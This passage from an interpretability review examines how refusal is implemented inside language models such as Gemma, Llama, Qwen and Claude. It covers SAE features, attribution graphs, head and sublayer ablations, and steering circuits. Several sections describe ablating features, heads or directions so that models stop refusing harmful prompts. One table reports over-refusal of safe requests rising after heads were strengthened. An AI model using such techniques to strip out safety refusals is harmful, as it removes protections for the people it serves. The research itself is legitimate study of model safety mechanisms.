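Many of the features that survived pruning, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. Leaving them out of the ablation reduced the number of prompts on which refusal failed from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma and from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama, even though setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing by itself. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the inactive features become active when the ablation suppresses earlier ones, and then help to preserve the refusal.

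This resembles the dormant backup heads that Gong and colleagues described, but a dormant feature doesn't necessarily mean a dormant component. The encoder sets small values to zero, so a slight change in the residual stream can push a feature past its threshold and make it appear to switch on. The gradual responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured could produce the same pattern.

The positions where the features become active raise a further doubt about Llama. After the ablation, 74% of its dormant features became active on the prompt's formatting tokens, about 97% of these on the marker that opens every text. This marker comes before the request, so activity there cannot depend on whether the request is harmful. These features must be reacting to the ablation itself. Yeo and colleagues excluded the same marker from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large.

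Such features could still affect refusal, because later tokens attend to the marker. Prakash and colleagues tested this by increasing the features' activation on the marker in harmless prompts. Gemma called meditation harmful and, at higher settings, refused to discuss it. Llama did not clearly refuse, although some of its replies contained a stray "no". Gemma's dormant features were also active on a wider range of tokens, with only 16% of their activity on the opening marker. The evidence that dormant features are real backups for refusal is therefore stronger in Gemma than in Llama.

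The last stage of the study looked for features that work together. Prakash and colleagues fitted a factorization machine, a model that gives each feature its own weight and also scores every pair:

ŷ = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ (vᵢ·vⱼ)zᵢzⱼ

Each feature i has a short learned vector vᵢ, and two features interact strongly if the product vᵢ·vⱼ is large. The researchers fitted these vectors to harmful and harmless prompts and added features whose vectors resembled those of the active features they had already found. This raised the total to 2,702 features in Gemma and 556 in Llama. Ablating only the added features stopped refusal on 89% of the 372 remaining Llama prompts, but on 3% of the corresponding Gemma prompts.

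In Llama, ablating the added features switched off 12% of the original ones on average and weakened the rest by 81%. The added features therefore seem to act largely through the original ones.

Prakash and colleagues also selected Llama features with a linear probe, but ablating those features worked on only 101 prompts. They infer that refusal features interact non-linearly. However, they ranked the probe's features by weight and the factorization machine's by similarity to features already known to matter. The second ranking used helpful information that the first didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interactions.

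### Attribution graphs

SAE studies identify features but give only indirect evidence about how one feature affects another. Attribution graphs trace these effects on a particular prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model released by Anthropic in October 2024.

The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* introduces the method, which replaces the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, a transcoder has a large set of features that are mostly inactive. An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude had 30 million features.

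The researchers correct for its mistakes by adding error nodes, which hold the difference between the real and predicted outputs. They also fix the attention shares and normalisation scales at the values they had on the prompt. With these fixed, the input to any feature t is a sum:

input(t) = Σₛ a(s)w(s, t) + contributions from token embeddings, errors and constants

Here a(s) is the activation of an earlier feature s, and w(s, t) is how much one unit of that activation adds to t's input. If s has an activation of 4 and w(s, t) is 0.5, the connection from s to t has a strength of 2. The researchers discard weak connections and group related features by hand.

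The resulting circuit combines the component and direction accounts of refusal. Its parts are learned features, each of which reads along one direction and writes along others. Attention heads appear only in the connections between features at different tokens.

#### Why Claude refuses to advertise bleach and ammonia

In the main refusal example, a user asks Claude for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Claude will write an advertisement for either chemical alone. Its refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the word "I".

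Features for the individual words activate features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals. These activate features for harmful requests, then features for contexts in which the assistant should refuse, and finally features that promote "I" at the start of a refusal. Features for the conversation format also contribute. Another group of features promotes warnings to the user, but the refusal and assistant features normally inhibit it.

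The researchers tested this account in the real model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their usual values:

| Features suppressed | Reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Writes the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | Writes something closer to a public safety notice |
| Conversation format | Gives an immediate warning instead of the usual refusal |

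The last two rows resemble the result in Qwen3-4B, where refusals often became warnings after Liu and colleagues ablated 50 neurons. In both models, knowledge of a danger can affect the reply even when the model doesn't give the standard refusal. The first row shows that this knowledge was necessary for the refusal on this prompt, though negative values are a stronger intervention than ablation.

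In the attribution graph for a direct question about how to make a bomb, features for "make" and "bomb" combine into features for making a bomb, which then lead to refusal. Patching between two prompts that both contain "make" would miss that word's contribution. An attribution graph needs only one prompt, so it can include this contribution.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for patterns across 200 harmful prompts. Using connection weights that do not depend on a particular prompt, they found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. The features' output directions formed loose groups, which suggests something more complicated than a single yes-or-no signal. Features for specific harms, such as blackmail or assassination, fed into more general features for harmful requests. The general features were often active on the line breaks between the request and the reply,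 much as the harm signal in Llama 2 appeared at a bracket after the request.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a similar dependence on format in Gemma 2. In one example, transcoder features linked to refusal were almost inactive partway through a harmful reply. Inserting the tokens that normally begin the assistant's turn made these features strongly active.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the refusal directions in earlier work may represent harm in general instead of refusal. The experiments in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* suggest that directions taken from the end of the prompt do represent refusal. The two studies used different models, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's safety training may be stronger.

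The graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The bleach example is therefore good evidence that such a chain can exist, but weak evidence that most refusals work this way.

#### What frozen attention leaves out

Fixing the attention shares makes the connections simple to calculate, but it leaves the QK circuits out of the explanation. A graph can show that information about bleach reached the end of the prompt, but not why a head attended to that word. The graph also adds together all the heads that carry a connection, so it does not show which heads they are.

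One of Lindsey and colleagues' examples shows that this can matter for refusal. Claude began a harmful answer and, after a sentence, broke off with "However". When the researchers switched off features that mark a new sentence and kept attention frozen, the model mostly refused directly. When they switched off the same features but let attention change, it continued to answer. The results were opposite, so an important part of the mechanism lay in attention and was missing from the graph.

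Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later filled in part of this gap. Before normalisation into shares, a head's attention score is a product of the stream at two positions. If SAEs express both streams as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ(dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here feature i is active at the position that attends, feature j is active at the position it may attend to, and W_QK is the head's QK circuit matrix. If a term is large, its pair of features makes the head attend. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to a connection.

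Their examples do not include refusal, but one shows why it can matter which attention heads are involved. Claude answered yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Similar features on the word "banana" contributed in both cases, but different heads carried them. One set of heads responded to matching properties and the other to mismatches, so a graph without heads would omit the step that decides the answer.

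Zhou and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2 concerns the same part of the computation. They flattened the attention of a few heads, which stopped many refusals. Explaining this result with features would require the newer method or one like that in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, which traces the causes of attention without a replacement model.

### How the choice of dictionary and features affects the evidence

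Reconstruction error can hide part of a refusal signal. The projection on the refusal direction r is

r·x = r·b_dec + z₁(r·d₁) + z₂(r·d₂) + … + r·ε

Prakash and colleagues leave the error term ε in place when they ablate features, which avoids damaging the model but also preserves any refusal signal in ε. In the ten-head model, where refusal requires more than 4 units, an error term with 5 units could keep the model refusing even with every feature ablated. This might partly explain their lower success rate in Gemma. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that removing the error terms from feature circuits severely disrupts the model, so these terms contain more than noise.

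The number of features does not reliably indicate the number of mechanisms. A larger dictionary often divides a broad feature into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. One feature for harmful requests might become separate features for weapons, fraud and hacking. Ablating one would leave the others, which could look like redundancy in the model. Researchers also train SAEs separately for each layer, so a signal that persists through ten layers may count as ten features. The 2,538 features in Gemma and the several dozen in Claude could therefore reflect one refusal signal or many.

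The features in a dictionary also depend on its training data. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pre-training data. They suggest that models learn about specific harms during pre-training and that later training connects these to refusal. Yeo and colleagues used SAEs trained on base models and checked that they worked on the chat versions, but a dictionary can reconstruct activations well overall and still lack a good feature for refusal. This might help explain why most of the features that Prakash and colleagues found, with SAEs from the same two collections, had labels about programming or punctuation. Features also depend on the random starting point of training. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two SAEs trained on the same data shared only about 30% of their features.

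*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially individual neurons, and builds attribution graphs directly from neurons. At practical levels of sparsity, one published collection of transcoders reproduced the model's behaviour better than a small set of the model's neurons did, but Top-k transcoders did not. If a refusal feature closely matches a single neuron, the component and feature accounts would describe the same thing.

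The choice of features is the main reason to doubt that SAE results confirm a refusal direction. Yeo et al. and Prakash et al. both began with features whose columns lie close to r. Ablating enough of these features reduces the projection on r, so refusal should fail if r controls it. Their experiments show which features make up the direction in a given dictionary, but they were very unlikely to find a mechanism that works along a very different direction. Yeo et al. acknowledge that the search depends on the quality of the refusal direction.

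Searches that do not start from r have given mixed results. Prakash and colleagues adapted O'Brien and colleagues' selection method, and ablating the features it selected produced harmful answers on at most 10% of prompts in Gemma and 7% in Llama. This could mean that r is an unusually good guide to refusal, or that features active during a refusal mostly concern its wording. Joad and colleagues rebuilt their refusal directions from features selected using much the same contrast that defines difference in means, so those features are not independent evidence.

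Newer work changes which runs are compared or how features are selected. *CRaFT* (2026) uses circuits of cross-layer transcoder features to select refusal features. *CircuitSteer* (2026) argues that activations at the last token of the prompt mostly encode the input, and takes features from the first token of the reply instead. It also compares the same harmful prompt under different conditions, so the two runs do not differ in harmful content. This comparison helps separate refusal from harm, but the model may already have begun to refuse by the first token of the reply, so some of the features could be effects of the decision to refuse.

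The attribution graphs of Claude come closest to a search that doesn't presuppose a refusal direction, because they start from the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues did not report how closely the features they found align with the difference-in-means direction r in the same model. Measuring that alignment, then ablating the features while restoring only the projection on r, would show whether the circuit controls refusal through r.

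## Which components write the refusal direction

Direct feature attribution ranks components by how much each contributes to the residual stream's projection onto the refusal direction r. Arditi and colleagues applied it to Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their 13 models, and identified the eight attention heads that write most along r at the last token of harmful prompts. When the model failed to refuse, these heads wrote much less along r.

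When refusal failed, the eight heads had also shifted some of their attention from the request, which contains the harmful content, to other parts of the prompt. The weights in a head's OV circuit are fixed, so a change in where the head attends can be enough to change what it writes. This agrees with what Zhou and colleagues inferred after flattening attention in Llama 2, that certain heads matter because they extract harmful content from the prompt.

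The projection of the whole stream fell to about the level of harmless requests, so the contributions of some components had to fall. Those could have been components other than the eight heads, such as heads that write against refusal, which Yin and colleagues found in reasoning models. Arditi and colleagues did not restore the eight heads' outputs to see whether refusal returned, so the heads may only pass on a signal that earlier components computed. The analysis also covers only one model and one way for refusal to fail.

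### Sets of sublayers that supply the direction

Siu and colleagues looked for components that supply enough of r to affect replies. They studied Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion parameters). In each model they chose the layer where removing r from the stream stopped the most refusals, which was roughly halfway through the network. The candidates were the initial token vectors and the 26 to 38 attention and MLP sublayers upstream of that layer.

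Their search began with r removed from every candidate's output. It then exempted candidates one at a time, in two stages:

1. The first stage used only the projection on r. At each step, it exempted the candidate that mattered least to the reduction in this projection, and it stopped when a further exemption would have preserved less than 95% of the reduction.
2. The second stage used full replies. At each step, it exempted the candidate that mattered least to the share of harmful answers, and it stopped when any further exemption would have lowered this share by more than five percentage points.

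The table shows what remained. Its last two columns compare the effect on 512 new harmful prompts with that of removing r from the whole stream at the chosen layer.

| Model | Sublayers kept | Share of candidates | Effect of the kept sublayers | Effect of all the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 attention, 8 MLP | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 attention, 9 MLP | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
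| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 attention, 8 MLP | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 attention, 7 MLP | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

### Does a third of the sublayers count as localised?

The refusal signal is clearly not spread evenly across sublayers, though the evidence is weaker in Qwen3-4B. The excluded sublayers outnumber the kept ones in all four models, so they would have had the larger effect if every sublayer contributed equally. In Gemma and Phi, they had almost no effect.

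In every model, however, the kept sublayers include an unbroken run of five to eight MLPs that ends just before the chosen layer. The result may therefore mean little more than that the layers shortly before the point of measurement write most of what is measured there. Comparing each set with an equal number of sublayers from just before the chosen layer would show whether the search found anything more specific.

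A sublayer is also a large unit. The seven MLPs kept in Qwen3-4B contain about 68,000 neurons, over a thousand times as many as the 50 that Liu and colleagues ablated in the same model. A set that large would not count as localised in a study of heads or neurons.

The sets are not unique either. Before the second stage, exempting any single sublayer made almost no difference, because the others compensated. Individual sublayers became important only after the search had discarded most of the alternatives. At 55–73% of the steps in the second stage, at least two candidates were practically tied. When Siu and colleagues broke these ties at random, 8 to 12 sublayers appeared in every version of a model's set, while another 3 to 9 varied between versions with little effect on the results. The sets therefore partly resemble the ten-head model, in which any five heads would do, except that only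 some of their sublayers are interchangeable.

The search is more sensitive to its settings than Siu and colleagues suggest. They describe the results as stable to within about five percentage points, but when they lowered the first-stage threshold from 95% to 90%, the share of harmful answers fell by 13 to 20 points in three of the four models, so the exact percentage of sublayers means little. The results do support the looser claim that a band of layers before the middle of the network builds most of the signal.

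Another result suggests that the sets are fairly specific to refusal. In Phi-4-mini, removing r from every upstream component lowered accuracy on general knowledge by 22.4 points and on mathematics by 28.1. Removing it from only the kept sublayers lowered each by less than 2 points. However, the second intervention also left about half of the stream's coordinates untouched, so the choice of sublayers may not fully explain the smaller drop.

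### Attention distinguishes the prompts, while MLPs write on all of them

The kept sets contain 32 MLP sublayers and only 13 attention sublayers, yet the largest individual contributions to r come from attention. Siu and colleagues measured each sublayer's contribution by subtracting its average output on harmless prompts from its average output on harmful ones, then projecting the difference onto r. Attention sublayers tend to write along r on harmful prompts and orthogonal to it or against it on harmless ones, while MLPs mostly write along r on both.

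This could explain an odd result in Qwen3-4B. Exempting two of its kept MLPs from the removal of r lowered the share of harmful answers by around 10 percentage points, as if they supported refusal, even though their negative contributions suggest that they work against it. Suppose such an MLP writes 3 units along r on harmful prompts and 4 on harmless ones. Its contribution by the difference measure is −1, but removing r from its output still removes 3 units on a harmful prompt.

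A steady signal of this kind can be necessary for refusal without carrying any information about harm. If the MLPs write 3 units along r on every prompt and attention adds 3 more on harmful ones, harmful prompts reach 6 and harmless ones stay at 3. A model that refuses above 4 would then refuse only the harmful prompts. Removing either part leaves a harmful prompt at 3, so the model complies. An experiment that only removes r would therefore make the two parts look equally important, although only attention's contribution differs between harmful and harmless prompts.

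### The problem of circular selection

Some heads write more than others even along a random direction, and their share can look large. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, as Llama-2-7b-chat does, and their projections on a random direction vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The top 3%, or 31 heads, would average about 2.3 and add up to about 70, which would usually be more than the sum over all 1,024 heads.

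An experimenter could then correctly report that a few heads supply more than the entire projection, and that ablating them sharply reduces the projection while ablating random heads does not, but neither result would be evidence about refusal.

One way to avoid this problem is to select components by a criterion that does not involve r. Another is to measure an outcome that the selection does not guarantee, such as the model's full replies. Siu and colleagues took the second approach in their second stage and in their final test on new prompts. But they removed only the part of each component's output along r, so they could not have found a component that affects refusal in any other way.

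### Heads chosen by attention and heads chosen by projection

Chu and colleagues used both kinds of selection in the same models, so their study helps separate circular results from independent ones. They examined six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Guanaco and Qwen families. They propose a circuit made up of detection heads that respond to a harmful word, safety neurons that strengthen the resulting signal, and refusal heads that write it into the reply.

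They found the detection heads with 51 pairs of prompts like the one with "bomb" and "model". Each head's score is

D = average over pairs of [A_harmful(last, t) − A_neutral(last, t)]

where A(last, t) is the share of attention that the last prompt token gives to position t, the position of the word that differs. A head that gives 30% of its attention to "bomb" and 5% to "model" would score 0.25 on that pair.

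Chu and colleagues used a refusal direction to find the refusal heads and safety neurons. For each layer, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the model's reply to the harmful prompt, then subtracted the same average for its reply to the neutral one. They ranked heads and neurons by how far their outputs extend along this direction while the model writes a refusal. The direction probably captures more than refusal, since an apology and a set of instructions also differ in vocabulary and format.

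The refusal heads therefore write along the refusal direction by definition. The detection heads' score, by contrast, depends only on the QK circuit. A head could attend strongly to "bomb" and copy nothing relevant to refusal from it, so any effect of detection heads on the refusal direction would be an empirical finding about the model.

#### What happens when the detection heads change

The best test is to swap only the detection heads' outputs between the harmful and neutral runs of a pair and measure how much the refusal heads then write along the refusal direction. Results are given as a share of the normal gap between the two runs.

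| Model | Neutral outputs copied into the harmful run | Harmful outputs copied into the neutral run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama 2 | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% |

In five models, the detection heads clearly influence the refusal heads. The swap changes nothing upstream of the detection heads, so the link can't be due to an earlier component that drives both. The effect is larger in the second column for every model, as expected if several routes carry the signal.

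Chu and colleagues also found that zeroing the safety neurons weakened the refusal heads even more than zeroing the detection heads did. They take this as a sign that the neurons mediate between the detection heads and the refusal heads. This evidence is close to circular, because they chose neurons that write along the refusal direction, and zeroing those neurons removes some of that direction from the residual stream that later heads copy from. They used random neurons for comparison, which are as weak a control here as random features were for Yeo and colleagues.

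The detection heads also write along the refusal direction, and they do so more selectively than the refusal heads. In Llama 2, their output along it was 0.065 on harmful prompts and 0.020 on ordinary harmless ones, a ratio of about 3. The refusal heads wrote 0.235 and 0.148, a ratio of only 1.6. The detection heads were also more selective in Guanaco and Qwen3, the other two models tested. It would help to know how much randomly chosen heads write along the direction, and how much the selection of detection heads depends on the 51 pairs. A stability test on random subsets of the pairs covered the refusal heads and safety neurons but not the detection heads.

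#### Strengthening the components

Chu and colleagues then doubled the output weights of the top 3% of detection heads and of refusal heads, and in some models also multiplied those of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. According to their summary, the average share of safe replies to prompts designed to defeat safety training rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, although their results for the six models average 70.7%.

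The most relevant result for locating refusal is that doubling the detection heads alone raised the average share of safe replies from 42% to 66%, on prompts that were not adapted to the change. A score based purely on attention had therefore found heads that affect what models write, which no choice of refusal direction could have guaranteed. In Llama 3, safe replies rose from 72% to 97%, even though replacing the detection heads' outputs with neutral ones had almost no effect on the refusal heads. Its detection heads presumably influence replies by some other route.

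The changes also made most of the models refuse more harmless requests. On 1,000 requests that sound harmful but are safe, over-refusal rose in five of the six models:

| Model | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 38.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 | 69.4% | 64.2% |
| Mistral | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| Guanaco | 19.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3 | 26.1% | 35.9% |

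Chu and colleagues call the increases modest and suggest that the change sharpens the line between harmful and harmless requests. Llama 2 fits this description, but the other models seem to have become more likely to refuse in general, which also happens when researchers add a refusal direction. Accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by about two points on average. Llama 2's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, rose from 11.6 to 18.4.

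When Chu and colleagues tripled or quadrupled the heads' outputs, several models gave fewer safe replies than before any change. This suggests that refusal doesn't depend only on how much the heads write along the refusal direction. Scaling a head enlarges everything it writes, including the parts unrelated to refusal, and general knowledge scores were already falling at these settings.

### Early attention and late MLPs

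The conclusion of *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with the finding that attention contributes most. Weng, He and colleagues compared 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They measured recognition of harm separately from the writing of refusal, without using a refusal direction for either.

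Recognition was tested with linear probes trained to tell harmful from harmless prompts using only what one attention or MLP sublayer adds to the residual stream. Averaged over layers, probes on attention outputs did better than probes on MLP outputs in all 36 models, with the largest advantage in early layers. Adding an early attention output also made the whole stream easier to classify, while adding an MLP output made almost no difference or made classification slightly harder, presumably because the MLP had read the same information from the stream.

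For refusal, they took the stream h at any layer, applied the model's final normalisation and output matrix as if h were the last layer, and compared the scores z of refusing and complying tokens:

E(h) = log Σ exp(z_refusing) − log Σ exp(z_complying)

The researchers measured a sublayer's refusal writing as the change in E when its output is added to the residual stream. They then subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones. For example, an MLP that raises E from 1 to 3 on harmful prompts and from 1 to 1.5 on harmless ones scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

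MLPs wrote more of the refusal direction than attention did in all 18 chat models when contributions were summed over layers. Attention sublayers partly cancelled one another, and their negative contributions were typically larger than their positive ones. The choice of tokens mattered little. Across four token lists in three models, MLPs wrote more in 11 of 12 cases, and attention wrote slightly more in the other.

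#### What safety training changes

Probes could already read information about harm from base models, and they did not systematically improve after chat training. In all 18 pairs, MLPs wrote more of the refusal direction in the chat model than in the base model. Much of this writing also seemed to move to the end of the network. The median share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%.

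The chat format may partly explain the move to later layers. In the main comparison, only the chat models received this format. Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement on six pairs of base and chat models, giving both versions the same plain text. MLP writing was still stronger after training in all six pairs, but the share of it in the last quarter of layers rose in only two. In Gemma 4 12B, that share fell from 20% to 15%.

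These results can be reconciled with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that the largest weight changes in Qwen2.5-7B were all in attention. Weng and colleagues measured what MLPs write, which depends on their input as well as their weights. An MLP with unchanged weights would write more of the refusal direction if attention sent it a stronger signal, which is close to what Liu and colleagues proposed.

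Reasoning models write the refusal direction at a similar point. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, probes could detect harm throughout the chain of thought, but MLPs wrote little of the refusal direction until just before the visible answer, where the median jumped to 16.8. With reasoning turned off, the median at that point was 13.9, so the jump doesn't depend on the reasoning. A model can evidently keep information about harm available for hundreds of tokens without turning it into a refusal.

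#### Testing the link between the two

Weng and colleagues tested whether recognition leads to refusal, which separate measures of the two cannot show. They copied the outputs of a block of attention sublayers from a harmful run into a matched harmless one, and vice versa. They then repeated the swap while holding a few later MLPs at the outputs they would have had without it. If the attention signal reaches the reply through those MLPs, holding them fixed should block it.

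In Gemma 4 12B, the swap raised the number of refusals on 100 harmless requests from 14 to 58, but only to 16 when the later MLPs were held fixed. In Qwen3-8B, it raised refusals from 11 to 39, and to 14 with the MLPs fixed. In Qwen3.5-9B, the swap left refusals at 29 and changed E only slightly, and holding the MLPs fixed blocked less than a fifth of that change.

A control experiment supports the special role of MLPs. The researchers held either the MLPs or the attention sublayers fixed in the same later layers, using new prompts in three models. Holding the MLPs fixed blocked 27–83% of the effect on E, while holding attention fixed blocked at most 19% and made the effect larger in two models.

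Holding randomly chosen later MLPs fixed blocked 30% of the effect in Qwen3-8B, compared with 65–69% for the selected ones. The choice of MLPs mattered less in Gemma 4 12B, where random ones blocked 74–84% and selected ones 82–87%. In Gemma at least, many different sets of late MLPs can carry most of the signal. The experiment therefore supports a route from attention to MLPs but does not identify a small circuit.

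### Why the two studies disagree about attention

Siu et al. and Weng et al. measured different things in mostly different layers, so their results are more compatible than they appear from their summaries.

| | Siu and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers covered | Up to about the middle | All |
| What a sublayer contributes to | The direction r at a middle layer | The scores of refusing and complying tokens |
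| How they compare types | Largest single contributions | Sum over all layers |
| Larger contributor | Attention | MLP |

Much of the difference comes from which layers each study examined. Siu and colleagues examined components only up to the layer that supplies r, which excluded the late MLPs that dominate the other study's results.

The measures also favour different layers. E applies the model's output matrix to every layer, and this matrix fits the last layer best. Suppose an attention head in layer 10 writes strongly along r, but r has little direct effect on the scores of words such as "sorry" until later MLPs respond to it. The head would score high on Siu and colleagues' measure and close to zero on Weng and colleagues' measure, which would credit the later MLPs instead. Part of the late concentration could therefore come from E itself.

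Both statements could hold even within the same layers. If two attention sublayers contribute 4 units each and nine MLPs contribute 1 unit each, the attention sublayers are the largest single contributors, but the MLPs contribute more in total. Most plausibly, attention brings information about harm to the end of the prompt and writes much of r by the middle of the network, and late MLPs then turn this signal into a preference for refusing words. Applying both measures to every sublayer of one model would test this directly.

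### Refusals for lack of knowledge

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* extends the search to refusals unrelated to harm. It introduces 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one type of set, one prompt asks how to find the phone number of a fictitious person, which the model can't know, and another asks the same about a real person whose number is private. The other two are similar requests that the model should answer. The study covers versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both as released and after further training on the two kinds of refusal.

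A difference in means for each kind of refusal gave two directions with a cosine of 0.70–0.79 at the layer where they agreed best. The researchers add that each direction has a projection of 0.92–0.95 on the direction midway between them, but this follows from the cosine and is not additional evidence. Two unit vectors with a cosine of c each have a projection of √((1 + c)/2) on the direction midway between them, which gives 0.92 for c = 0.70 and 0.95 for c = 0.79.

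The agreement is still higher than the 0.4–0.6 that Joad and colleagues typically found between categories in Gemma 2. Matching the prompts raises it by removing topic differences that would make the directions less similar, and choosing the layer with the best agreement raises it further.

A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their harmless counterparts also separated knowledge refusals from theirs with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58–63% on safety refusals. The part that distinguishes the two kinds of refusal becomes prominent only in the last layers, where it promotes words such as "illegal" and "privacy" for safety refusals. The researchers conclude that the decision to refuse forms first and the specific reason follows.

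Their evidence about components is less consistent. They ranked heads by how much more each writes along a chosen direction on refused prompts than on matched answerable ones. In all three further-trained models, ablating the five heads that write most along the common direction reduced the projection on it more than ablating random heads did. Patching these heads into answerable prompts increased the projection. These results are largely circular, because the heads were chosen for their projections on that direction. The heads were in the last fifth of the network in Llama and Qwen, but between 12% and 60% of the way through in Gemma.

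A second set of ablations targeted ten heads that write along the part specific to knowledge refusals. On knowledge prompts, this generally reduced the projection on that part, again as expected from how the heads were selected. On safety prompts, which were not used to select the heads, the projection fell less in Llama and Qwen and rose in Gemma. Ablating the common heads changed the projection on the knowledge-specific part only slightly, and in varying directions. Later components presumably respond to the missing output.

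The researchers also zeroed each MLP in turn. In Llama and Qwen, zeroing the last few changed the knowledge-specific part much more on knowledge prompts than on safety prompts. This fits the late MLP writing that Weng and colleagues measured and suggests that some of it concerns the stated reason for a refusal. The pattern was weaker in Gemma 2 9B, where Liu and colleagues could not reduce refusal by ablating any number of neurons. Gemma may spread refusal over more components than the other models, or its extra normalisation steps may interfere with both methods. The researchers did not test whether the models still refused after zeroing, so their results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

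## Which components turn a refusal direction into output

A refusal direction affects the reply only through the components that read it. Cheng and colleagues traced these components in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B by steering each model at one layer near the middle and following the effects to the output. They added a vector at every token to make the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracted it to suppress refusals of harmful ones. Siu and colleagues had studied the earlier step of how the direction gets into the residual stream.

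### Tracing the effect of a steering vector

The circuits in this study consist of edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. A head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, so an edge can lead into its QK circuit or its OV circuit. The circuits exclude edges before the steering layer because the vector can't affect them.

Patching experiments usually compare runs on two different prompts. Here both runs process the same text, one with the steering vector and one without, so differences in topic or wording can't affect the comparison. The search has four steps:

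1. The researchers generate replies with and without steering, and keep the prompts on which steering turned a refusal into an answer or the reverse.
2. They run the model on each prompt and its steered reply, once with the vector and once without. At each token of the reply, they note the next token that the steered run prefers, y, and the one that the unsteered run prefers, y*. The measure is m = logit(y) − logit(y*). They skip positions where the two runs agree.
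3. They estimate how much each edge from u to v contributes to m:

   effect(u → v) ≈ (u_steered − u_unsteered) · g(v)

Here g(v) is the gradient of m at v's input (how fast m changes with that input), averaged over ten steering strengths. They average the effects over all positions and replies.
4. They keep the edges with the largest effects and discard any that don't lie on a path from the steering layer to the output.

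They also ran the comparison on the unsteered replies and combined the results.

To test a circuit C, they steered the model but held every edge outside C at its unsteered value. The score, called faithfulness, is

F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the empty circuit, which is the same as no steering. Suppose m averages −4 without steering and 6 with it. A circuit that raises m to 4.5 has a faithfulness of 8.5/10 = 0.85, the level that Cheng and colleagues required.

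| Model | Edges from the steering layer on | Edges needed for 0.85 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The edges outside the circuit recovered almost none of the effect at any circuit size, so the steered signal seems to have no alternative route of comparable strength. By contrast, many of the sublayers that write the refusal direction can replace one another.

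The percentages make the circuits sound smaller than they are, because between 69% and 81% of the edges in these models lead into queries and keys. Those edges matter little for steering, so a search could easily discard most of the network. This also weakens the control in which random circuits twice as large had a faithfulness below 0.1, since most of their edges would have led into queries and keys. Random edges with the same mix of destinations would be a fairer comparison.

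Averaging over positions also gives long replies a lot of weight. In Gemma, 80 steered answers to harmful requests supplied 10,280 positions, or about 129 each. For most of these positions, the preceding text already shows that the model is answering. The circuit may therefore have more to do with continuing an answer than with choosing, in the first few words, whether to answer or refuse. Most other studies of refusal measure that initial choice.

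### Different vectors with interchangeable circuits

For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues trained two more steering vectors at the same layer as the difference-in-means vector. One was trained to maximise the probability of replies with the desired behaviour, and the other to make those replies more probable than undesired ones. The three vectors point in quite different directions, with pairwise cosines of only 0.10–0.42.

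Their circuits were nevertheless interchangeable. A circuit found with one vector recovered most of the steering effect of either of the others. The circuits also had many edges in common, according to the measure

overlap = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / min(|C₁|, |C₂|)

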